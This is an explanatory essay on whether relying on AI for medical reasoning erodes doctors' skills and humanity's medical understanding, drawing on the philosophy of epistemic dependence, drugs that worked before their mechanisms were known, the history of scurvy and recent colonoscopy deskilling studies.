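# Long-run dependence on AI for medical understanding

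## The argument, the opposing view and the terms both use

Long-run dependence on AI for medical understanding is the prospect that AI systems will hold much of the knowledge about diseases and treatments, while people lose the ability to work it out for themselves. Doctors already ask AI systems millions of clinical questions, and researchers use them to look for new drugs. Some people fear that this dependence will leave humans helpless. Others think the fear is misplaced while patients are dying of diseases that AI might help cure.

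A hypothetical case shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an AI system proposes treating a fatal scarring disease of the lungs with two old drugs that nobody had thought of combining. Doctors run a large randomised trial, which assigns patients to the drugs or a placebo by chance, and the treated patients live years longer. A second trial gives the same result. Yet biologists cannot find the mechanism of action, the biological steps by which a treatment works, and the AI system's account involves thousands of interacting quantities that no expert can follow. Regulators approve the combination anyway (medicine has long used drugs with unknown mechanisms). Six years later, it stops working in one patient in ten. The doctors ask the AI system what to do next because they have nobody else to ask.

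### The argument

In its full form the worry has five steps.

1. People delegate medical reasoning to AI: they let a system do thinking that a person would otherwise have done.
2. Abilities that people do not use decay, and trainees who never exercise an ability never form it.
3. As fewer people can do the reasoning, the profession's general knowledge thins. (General knowledge is what a community shares, such as anatomy, disease mechanisms and standard treatments, as opposed to the facts about one patient.)
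4. People can then no longer check what the AI provides, repair it when it goes wrong, or replace it with something of their own.
5. So they are helpless if the AI fails, if it errs, or if whoever controls it withholds it.

The second step covers two processes that differ in how likely they are to be reversed. Deskilling is losing an ability through disuse, and practice may restore it. Never-skilling is never developing the ability because AI did the work that would have built it.

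If the first three steps hold, people become dependent on the AI system, meaning that they cannot do the task to an acceptable standard without it. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, described something close to this at a conference in New York: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Discomfort is less severe than inability, which is in turn less severe than helplessness. Helplessness is dependence with no way to check the system, replace it, or recover the lost ability in time. City dwellers depend on the electricity grid, but few would call them helpless, because engineers know how to repair it. The fourth step in effect claims that medicine would no longer have people with the equivalent expertise.

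The three possible failures in the last step also differ. Everyone notices an outage, but an error can go unnoticed for years, especially among people who can no longer check for one. Withholding requires an owner or a government with a reason to do it, so it depends as much on politics and contracts as on medicine.

### How much doctors already use AI

Survey data can partly check the first step. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Among those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered,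 so 72% is the better figure to compare with the 38%.

Much of this use is paperwork. In the AMA survey, 28% of physicians used AI to document visits and billing codes, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis. The fastest-growing use was summarizing research and standards of care, which is closer to medical reasoning and rose from 13% of physicians in 2024 to 39%. Use seems to have become more routine since that survey. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians said they used AI daily in a survey published in November 2026 by Doximity, an online professional network for doctors.

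The best-known product is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions and cites medical literature. The company told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites a Bloomberg report from seven months earlier that half of American doctors had signed up.

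A study in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026 examined how doctors use OpenEvidence, though three of its authors work for the company. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* explains that this count includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Just over half of all queries concerned clinical decisions, and physicians asked about treatment and management far more often than about diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay on the study, reports that many questions lay outside the asker's own specialty, from 35% of them in one branch of medicine to 88% in emergency medicine. It also reports that physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers.

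None of these figures measures delegation, because every doctor who uses a chatbot counts as one user. That includes a doctor who looks up a dose, as an older colleague might have done in a pocket handbook, and one who hands over the reasoning by describing the patient, asking what to do and doing it.

### The opposing view

The reply is that someone with a fatal lung disease needs a treatment that works, and an explanation found after their death doesn't help them. If regulators had held back the drug pair until biologists could explain it, patients would have died in the meantime without it. The helplessness is a forecast, while these patients are already ill.

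People who come to depend on AI for medical understanding would not be giving up an independence they once had. Hardly anyone who takes a blood-pressure tablet could say what it does in the body. The doctor who prescribed it knows more, but took most of that knowledge on trust from pharmacologists and trial reports. Nearly everyone has relied on medical knowledge they lack for as long as medicine has been a specialist trade, and they have generally benefited from it, so this reliance alone does not make people helpless.

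Some skills also stop mattering after people lose them. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled at the same conference that he used to worry about younger surgeons who had trained on keyhole and robotic operations. He wondered how they would deal with a complication when they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said in Tanner's account, the technology had advanced enough that surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. He added the condition that people have to work towards such solutions.

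AI may also add to what people can do. The philosopher Michael Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that scientists can build their own skills by using AI systems as tools or collaborators.

People who take the opposing view disagree with different steps of the argument. Some deny that dependence would ever turn into helplessness. Others accept that it might but think the cures are worth the risk. Evidence that doctors lose skills should worry the first group, but it may not persuade the second, because their argument depends on how many lives the cures would save.

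### Performing, checking and understanding

Both sides speak loosely of what doctors "know" or "can do", using these terms to cover three different things. One is performing a task, which means getting it done to standard, such as giving the lung drugs to the right patient at the right dose. A doctor with a good AI system can do that with very little knowledge of her own.

Checking a result means finding out whether it is right without relying on the AI system's word. The two trials did this for the drug pair, using a control group and an accurate count of deaths, without anyone needing to understand the mechanism. But a trial takes years and gives an average over many patients, so a doctor cannot use one to check whether the advice she has just received suits a particular patient. She has to rely on her own judgement or on the cited paper. According to the French-language commentary *OpenEvidence*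 (2026), the editors who commented on the JAMA study warned that even an answer with a reference may misread it or apply it to the wrong patient.

Understanding a treatment means knowing enough about how and why it works to predict when it will fail, adapt it and build on it. The doctors lack this understanding in the sixth year, when one patient in ten stops responding. They gave the treatment correctly, and trials had tested it about as thoroughly as anything in medicine, but neither fact helps them predict which patients will stop responding next or choose a third drug to add.

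Philosophers divide the last notion further. Stuart separates explanatory understanding (grasping a correct explanation) from objectual understanding (grasping how the parts of a subject fit together) and from pragmatic understanding, which is closer to being able to do something. He holds that pragmatic understanding takes skill, meaning an ability that a person has learned, can control and deserves some credit for. A radiologist who can pick out a tumour on an X-ray understands something about such images that a layman with perfect eyesight does not, even if she can't explain her method.

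So performing a task can involve some understanding of it, provided the person has the skill. When the AI system finds the tumour and the radiologist passes the finding on, the patient gets the same report, but the radiologist hasn't used her skill. If Stuart is right, a doctor who stops doing a task may lose part of her understanding along with the skill. The second step of the argument therefore concerns understanding as well as speed and convenience.

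### Who loses the ability

The extent of the loss also matters. If one clinician forgets how to read a heart tracing unaided, colleagues can still do it. If the whole profession forgets, patients have no doctor who can read one, but medical schools could teach the skill again from surviving textbooks, though this would take some years. Humanity loses the ability only if no living person has it and the written record is too incomplete to restore it.

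The argument covers all of these levels. Its second step is about individual clinicians and trainees, its third is about the profession, and its conclusion, in the boldest versions, is about everyone. Evidence from one level does not automatically apply to the next. For example, every doctor in a hospital may be out of practice at a procedure that plenty of people in the country can still teach.

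In the AMA survey, 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among current medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), while 28% were as concerned about losing their own skills. That second share was 35% among doctors with under ten years in practice.

The lung drugs don't fit neatly into any of these levels. Nobody ever understood the pair, so no understanding has been lost. But humanity could lose the ability to find out, which depends on having biologists who can study the question and laboratories willing to pay them to do it.

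### When the last expert is not a person

The opposing view is right that people relied on what others knew long before AI. The standard account is *Epistemic Dependence* ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge), a 1985 paper by the philosopher John Hardwig. It begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction.

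Hardwig gave a formula for the structure of such beliefs. In paraphrase, B may believe a claim, *p*, because he has good grounds for thinking that A has good grounds for it. Suppose *p* is the claim that a certain drug prevents strokes, A is a cardiologist and B is her patient. B's reasons are about A, her training and the inquiry she has carried out, and are not evidence about the drug. B may be unable to do, judge or even follow the research. Hardwig held that B's belief is still rational, and that B would usually do worse by insisting on thinking for himself. B can ask his family doctor, C, whether the cardiologist is any good, but then he relies on C as well.

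Experts are in the same position for most of the knowledge they use. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. He suggested that in such cases either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does. The JAMA figures show how common this is in medicine, where a specialist asking about a condition outside her field is in the same position as a layman.

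The chain of trust can be long, but Hardwig insisted that it must end with someone who has the evidence, since "truth claims cannot be established by an appeal to authority". All his experts were human. When a chatbot cites published trials, the chain still ends with the people who ran them, and the AI system is a link in the middle. In the invented case, the chain for the claim that the drugs work ends with the doctors who counted the deaths, but for any claim about why they work, or what to try when they fail, it ends with the AI system.

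This may change nothing for the patient, who could not have followed the cardiologist's reasoning either. It does affect the cardiologist and the people who used to back up her judgment. Hardwig noted that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can test one another's arguments and identify who is at fault. An AI system whose reasoning no human can follow has no human peers who can do this. People can ask a second AI system for its opinion, which makes C a machine too, or they can rely on the system's track record. A track record is a good reason for trust, as it is with a thermometer, but it has to come from cases like those the system will handle in practice. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, point out that evaluators have tested clinical AI tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style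 questions rather than the ones doctors ask in practice.

Another question is whether an AI system can be the "someone" at the end of Hardwig's chain. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has pragmatic understanding. On that view, the chain for the lung drugs ends with a system that produces good answers nobody understands. One could reply that the community now includes its machines, and that the community knows. But such a community can lose part of what it knows when a company withdraws its AI product, whereas a retiring cardiologist has usually trained a few successors.

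## Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In the invented case, regulators approved two lung drugs that no biologist could explain. They would have had plenty of precedent, because doctors already prescribe many drugs whose mechanism of action is unsettled, including some of their most useful ones.

### London's argument

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used this fact to answer critics who objected that the most accurate medical AI systems were black boxes, meaning that nobody could explain their answers. He argued that the critics were holding AI to a standard that medicine itself does not meet.

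It makes sense to expect a structural engineer to explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know nearly all the causes at work, from the strength of the steel to the load of the traffic. Her explanation gives other people a reason to trust her and a way to catch her mistakes. Doctors know much less about the causes at work in the body. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works.

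The explanations that medicine does have are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last and largest round of trials fail there. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

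London then considered how doctors make decisions. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so a doctor has to judge how far a patient's age or a second illness changes what to expect from a treatment. She may be unable to say what she based that judgement on, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on. An equally qualified colleague might judge differently. A rule that excluded AI systems for being opaque would also exclude much of ordinary medical practice.

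London concluded that tested accuracy should count for more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will harm some patients, and he called a blanket preference of that kind a "lethal prejudice". He argued that regulators should restrict even an accurate system to the tasks on which it has passed realistic tests, and that hospitals should keep auditing it.

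A well-known case shows why he wanted that restriction. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than average. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thought they had drawn the wrong lesson. The network had correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care.

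That is fair but incomplete. People noticed the problem because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If a hospital's staff had forgotten this, they would have had an accurate model and no reason to doubt it.

Philosophers have also answered London directly. Joshua Hatherley and his co-authors defend the value of interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a lethal prejudice. Justin Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against unexplained medical AI as a whole.

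### Metformin, paracetamol and anaesthetics

When a drug's mechanism is called unknown, researchers usually know a good deal about it but disagree about which part matters. Metformin, the most widely prescribed drug for type 2 diabetes, is an example. Before the 1990s, researchers thought it worked mainly by making the body's tissues, including the gut, use more glucose. Better methods of tracing glucose then suggested that the drug made the liver produce less of it. One popular explanation was that, in liver cells, metformin blocked complex I, a large protein that helps cells draw energy from food. But blocking complex I takes a concentration of metformin that ordinary doses produce only in the intestines.

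In *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested the gut explanation in mice. They bred mice whose intestinal lining contained a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I and that metformin does not block. If the drug worked through complex I in the gut, these mice should have resisted it, and they largely did. In ordinary mice, the gut made up for its lost energy by taking glucose from the blood. The resistance was only partial, so metformin may have other targets.

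Evidence from people also points to the gut. *Metformin increases glycolysis and the stress-induced cytokine GDF15 but not FGF21* cites findings that metformin is 30 to 300 times more concentrated in the intestine than in the blood, and that an intravenous dose lowers glucose less than an oral one. Khan and Khan (2026), in *Beyond the Liver*, review evidence, mostly from animals, that the drug also acts through the brain. Patients took the same tablets while these theories changed.

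Paracetamol has a less reassuring history. An American chemist first made it in 1878, and companies began selling it in the United States in 1950. In 2002 researchers proposed a single target for it, an enzyme they named COX-3, but later work largely failed to confirm that this mattered in humans. Researchers now think the body turns paracetamol into AM404, which acts on several pain pathways in the brain and spinal cord. *Paracetamol* (Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) calls the mechanism "incompletely defined". It also describes a large trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo for acute low back pain, a condition for which doctors had routinely recommended it. Paracetamol does work for fever and for other acute pain, so the lack of a known mechanism had harmed patients with back pain less than the lack of a proper trial, as London's argument would predict.

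Over 300 million patients a year receive general anaesthesia, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, and surgeons have used ether since 1846. Yet *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that researchers do not know which molecular targets matter most. *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* argues that each anaesthetic probably acts on several. Anaesthetists can manage without an answer partly because they watch the patient and adjust the dose throughout the operation. But doctors giving the invented lung drugs would learn of a failure only years later.

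### What a trial can establish without a mechanism

A randomised trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows how. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If the treated group does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

A trial's average result can hide large differences between patients. Suppose a drug adds two years to the lives of four patients in five and takes one year from the fifth. The trial will show an average gain of 1.4 years, but a doctor will not know whether her own patient would gain or lose time. Researchers can compare subgroups, but only by characteristics that somebody recorded, and chance distorts the results more in smaller groups. They also learn little from a two-year trial of one dose about the effects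 of half that dose, the tenth year of treatment, or the kinds of patients the organisers left out.

More trials would answer some of these questions, but there are far too many to answer them all this way. Twenty drugs can form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, and a thousand drugs can form almost half a million pairs. Somebody has to choose the few combinations worth testing.

### What understanding adds

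Knowing how a drug works helps pharmacologists choose which drug combinations to test first. If they know which liver enzymes break the drug down, they can start with other drugs that block or speed up those enzymes.

Researchers can also work out remedies for a drug's harm. Although nobody is certain how paracetamol relieves pain, toxicologists know how an overdose destroys the liver. *Antidotes in Clinical Toxicology* explains that the overdose overloads the body's usual ways of disposing of the drug, and the liver converts what remains into a poisonous by-product. A substance called glutathione neutralises this by-product until the supply runs out, so doctors give acetylcysteine, from which the body can make more. A trial could have confirmed that acetylcysteine worked, but people had a reason to try it because they understood how the overdose caused harm.

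Doctors don't always need to understand a drug's effect to work around it. Metformin makes the gut absorb the radioactive glucose that radiologists use to find tumours, so it can hide a cancer on a scan. Doctors noticed this, and by the early 2010s they were routinely stopping the drug before such scans, long before Sebo and colleagues explained the effect.

Choosing a dose for an unusual patient often depends on knowing how the body handles the drug. Doctors who know that the kidneys clear metformin can lower the dose for someone with weak kidneys, whatever they believe about its action in the gut. How the drug works can matter for dosing too. Sebo and colleagues found that metformin lowered glucose in mice given single large doses, but not in mice that drank it in their water. They think a large dose enters the gut lining faster than it can pass into the blood, and so builds up enough to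 block complex I. Many earlier experiments used drinking water or injections, so researchers now have reason to re-examine those results.

When a treatment stops working, knowing the mechanism can help researchers work out what to add. Some bacteria survive penicillin-type antibiotics by making an enzyme that breaks the drug apart. Knowing this, microbiologists looked for compounds that would block the enzyme, and doctors now often prescribe one of these with the antibiotic. The doctors with the lung drugs have no known mechanism to guide them, so they could only try one existing drug after another.

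Knowing how a drug works can also lead to new treatments. Once Sebo and colleagues had evidence for the gut explanation, they tested berberine, a plant compound taken as a supplement that does not chemically resemble metformin. It lowered glucose in mice by blocking complex I in the gut. The gut lining normally pumps most berberine back out. When they added a drug that stops the pump, about a fifteenth of the dose had a much larger effect. Similarly, *A non-toxic analgesic elicits cell-specific genomic and epigenomic modulation* describes SRP-001, a candidate painkiller that shares paracetamol's pain mechanisms.

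London could accept all of this and still insist that each new idea pass a trial before patients rely on it. His argument is about whether to trust an existing answer, and it doesn't cover how new ones will be found.

### How sailors lost a cure for scurvy

Scurvy shows what can happen when people have a remedy and misunderstand it. The disease loosens teeth, opens sores and eventually kills. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) reports an estimate that the disease may have killed more than two million sailors. The cause is a lack of vitamin C, which chemists did not identify until the 1930s.

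According to the medical history *Scurvy*, James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs in 1747 and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons did best. Lind published his findings in 1753, but they made little impression. The following year, according to the James Lind Library, a naval board rejected a proposal to supply sailors with fruit juice. The naval historian Christopher Lloyd (1963) wrote that the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 cases of scurvy in 1780 after a cruise of only six weeks.

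According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, Admiral Rodney's fleet in the West Indies followed the advice of the physician Gilbert Blane and lost nobody to scurvy in six months. In 1795 Blane finally persuaded the Admiralty to order three quarters of an ounce of lemon juice a day for every sailor. Half a century later, the reviewer of a German book, *Observations on Scurvy, Especially with Reference to Its Pathological Anatomy*, wrote that scurvy had since virtually "ceased to exist in the British navy".

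Nobody knew why lemon juice worked against scurvy. Harrison, in *Scurvy on sea and land*, finds that doctors still counted fatigue, weather and low spirits among the causes of the disease even after the juice had succeeded. Many people believed that the acid in the fruit was the cure. BBC's *James Lind* traces this theory to Lind himself, whereas BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* credits him with showing that vinegar and other acids did not work. In the 1860s the Admiralty switched to cheaper Caribbean limes, which people thought were more acidic than lemons, so those who believed the acid theory had no reason to suspect them. But the limes contained about half as much vitamin C as lemons, and boiling and storage destroyed much of that.

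For some time few sailors suffered from the change. The historian Edward Armston-Sheret (2024) explains in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* that steamships had shortened many voyages and diets had improved, so it was hard to tell whether lime juice did anything. Long polar expeditions were a harder test. The crews of the Alert and the Discovery, which sailed for the Arctic in 1875, took lime juice daily and still suffered badly from scurvy. Some doctors began to doubt that citrus juice had ever been the cure, although the outbreak could also have meant that this particular juice was weak.

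By 1900 the explorer Frederick Jackson and the physician Vaughan Harley had a new theory, that tainted food caused scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article for doctors, describes their experiments, in which they added tinned meat to the diet of monkeys. Monkeys that ate meat from a freshly opened tin stayed free of scurvy, while those that ate meat from a tin left open for days developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the stale meat with an apple or a banana every day and fell ill less severely. Jackson had also lived among Arctic people who ate fresh reindeer and no vegetables and did not get scurvy. His observation was sound, because fresh meat contains some vitamin C, but the theory was wrong, and the two men missed the clue that fruit had made the monkeys' illness milder.

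*Scurvy among the Troops* (1900) reports that a Professor Wright blamed scurvy on too much acid in the diet, although acid had earlier been considered the cure. The organisers of Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expedition of 1901 to 1904 worried more about tainted meat. On the advice of Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, and the explorer Fridtjof Nansen, they ruled out salt meat and began testing the tins for purity. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* reports that scurvy was still occurring in the First World War.

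London could fairly cite this history in support of his view. The Admiralty trusted a theory and switched from lemons to limes without a trial, though testing limes on a dozen sick sailors might have exposed the mistake. A navy with no theory might have kept buying lemons. But the Admiralty also changed the supplier, storage and processing of the juice, and nobody runs a trial for every change of that kind. Someone who knew that the juice contained a fragile substance would have known which changes to worry about.

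### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, has a name for what builds up when people use answers they cannot explain. Zittrain (2019), in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, urged readers to worry about what happens when AI gets things right, as well as when it goes wrong. People who accept a working answer without an explanation take on "intellectual debt", because they enjoy the benefit now and put off finding out why it works. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, gives aspirin as an example, dating its discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995. (The pharmacologist John Vane had found the main step by 1971, so the length of the debt depends on how much explanation one wants.)

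Zittrain writes that only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries about what happens as such gaps in understanding accumulate. People who do not know why a system works cannot easily predict how it will perform in unusual cases. Researchers have shown, for example, that small, deliberate changes to an image can make an AI system reverse a correct judgement about whether a patch of skin is cancerous.

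Unexplained systems can also affect one another. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices automatically. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round, until the cheaper copy of an ordinary used book about flies cost more than $1.7 million. Something similar could happen in a hospital if one AI system estimated each patient's risk, a second set doses from those estimates, and the first then learned from the results. Each system might have passed its own test without anyone having tested the two together.

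He is most concerned about science itself. Companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers that sell, while public funders who want quick results may draw academics away from looking for explanations. Unexplained answers would then accumulate where the people most interested in explaining them could not see them.

The comparison with debt is imperfect, because a loan must be repaid, while a drug that nobody understands may work for a century without harming anyone. The harm from not understanding a treatment comes when circumstances change, as they did with the limes. Most of Zittrain's examples of debts compounding also come from outside medicine. His best medical evidence is that doctors often discover dangerous drug combinations only after the drugs are on sale and patients have been harmed.

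### Whether AI differs from earlier trial and error

Zittrain compares machine learning to the old way of finding drugs, in which chemists tried substances on mice and kept what worked. The comparison holds well when an AI system proposes a new drug, because the result is still a molecule that biologists can study as they have studied metformin.

The precedent of treatments that worked before anyone knew why holds less well when an AI system chooses the treatment for each patient. Biologists then have no single drug to examine and must instead explain how the system chooses. The system's owner can also replace it with a new version under the same name, much as the Admiralty kept issuing a juice ration after the fruit changed from lemons to limes.

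The larger difference is who does the searching. A chemist who tested hundreds of substances had some reason for picking each one, and she learned from the failures even when she could not explain the success. London's argument leaves this out because it compares finished answers. When an AI system runs the search, it may store every failure without anyone learning from them. If AI systems supplied hundreds of useful treatments a year, laboratories could also fall far behind in explaining them, since researchers have spent decades on the mechanism of metformin alone.

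However, the history of scurvy gives little reason to trust human-led research, because people carried out every stage of it and misread the evidence for more than a century. AI systems may also help find mechanisms, which biologists could test like any other hypothesis, provided they can understand them.

Even London's safeguard depends on people who understand some medicine. They have to decide which outcomes a trial should measure, notice that a low risk score for patients with asthma looks odd, and think to check the lime juice before blaming scurvy on the meat.

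## How practising doctors lose a skill they delegate

People can make such checks only if they stay good at medicine while AI does more of it. Researchers have studied whether doctors keep their skills, most closely in colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

### How delegation could weaken a skill

*Ontological deskilling*, a paper by Heudel, Crochet and Filori on expertise in precision medicine, describes three changes in doctors who delegate a task to an AI system. They practise the task less, leave some of the thinking to the system, and move from doing the task to supervising it. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor spends about ten minutes searching live video of the bowel wall for small growths. An AI system can now draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious, so the doctor can wait for a box to appear and then decide whether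 the system is right, instead of searching the whole picture.

These changes may happen at different speeds. A doctor with decades of experience would probably lose an ability slowly through lack of practice. But her attention could slip on the first day she expects help, and recover once she knows none is coming.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment on attention in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI system missed, the typical reader caught 71% when working alone and 39% with the system switched on. The readers had not lost their skill, but they seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

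### The Polish study

An adenoma is a benign growth in the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer, so doctors remove any they find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the system was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre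 after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had been in practice for over 27 years. Before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the drop is real, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients in every thousand.

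The rate fell at all four centres. A commentary in the same journal called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

Budzyń and colleagues compared one period with an earlier one. This comparison was not randomised, although the larger trial randomly assigned which days had AI. Anything else that changed at the centres that winter could therefore also have lowered the rate.

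### What else could have lowered the rate

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients in the unaided group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in the detection rate. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and for more than a third of the patients they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

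The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period give another reason to suspect that the patients differed between the two periods. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. If the AI system helped and the patients were alike, the figure should have gone up. Perhaps the doctors had got so much worse that the system could not make up the difference, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

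The researchers had no record of withdrawal times either. Doctors do most of their searching while they draw the tube back out, and those who take longer tend to find more. If the doctors hurried in the second period, they would have missed adenomas without being any worse at recognising them.

The study also included only nineteen doctors, and a few of them account for much of the fall. The five women's adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% of patients to 22.4%. The fourteen men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if those centres had been somewhat lucky in the first period. But that kind of luck is a better explanation for the differences between centres than for the fall in the overall rate.

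Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the study's secondary outcomes did not significantly worsen, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same one-fifth drop as in the detection rate. The number per colonoscopy varies more from patient to patient, so the same fall is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed level, but the doctors found so few of these that the data would also fit a fall or a rise of nearly half.

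### Lost skill or lost attention

Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Reduced attention fits the numbers better than lack of practice does. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not counting any the researchers left out, compared with 795 in the first. People with decades of experience are unlikely to lose much ability in three months while still doing the task regularly.

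The researchers also cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In a letter to the journal, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) interpreted this as a sign that doctors had started looking for the system's markings instead of for polyps (the general name for such growths). A doctor with that habit might keep it when the AI is off.

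van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, which has the same title as the study, offered a more hopeful reading that they called "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They thought this was safe as long as hospitals kept up the abilities that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. The Polish study gives no sign of a gain elsewhere, although it was not designed to look for one. And doctors who saw more of the bowel wall ought to have found more adenomas.

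In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American in June 2026 (*Is AI ruining our skills?*) that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

If the doctors had only stopped looking as hard, they still had the skill, so this was not deskilling in the strict sense. Their patients would have been just as badly off. But the difference matters for long-run dependence, because a doctor can recover her attention much sooner than she can relearn a skill.

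### Longer studies in Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies from late 2021 to mid-2025. The researchers measured the share in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

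The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between the patients, that final rate was no better or worse than their rate before AI. Six of the thirteen doctors ended lower than they began, five ended higher and two ended about the same.

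Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, as would be expected if the cause is lost attention.

The Norwegian result does not rule out some loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. The researchers also excluded the smallest polyps, which include many of those that AI systems help doctors find.

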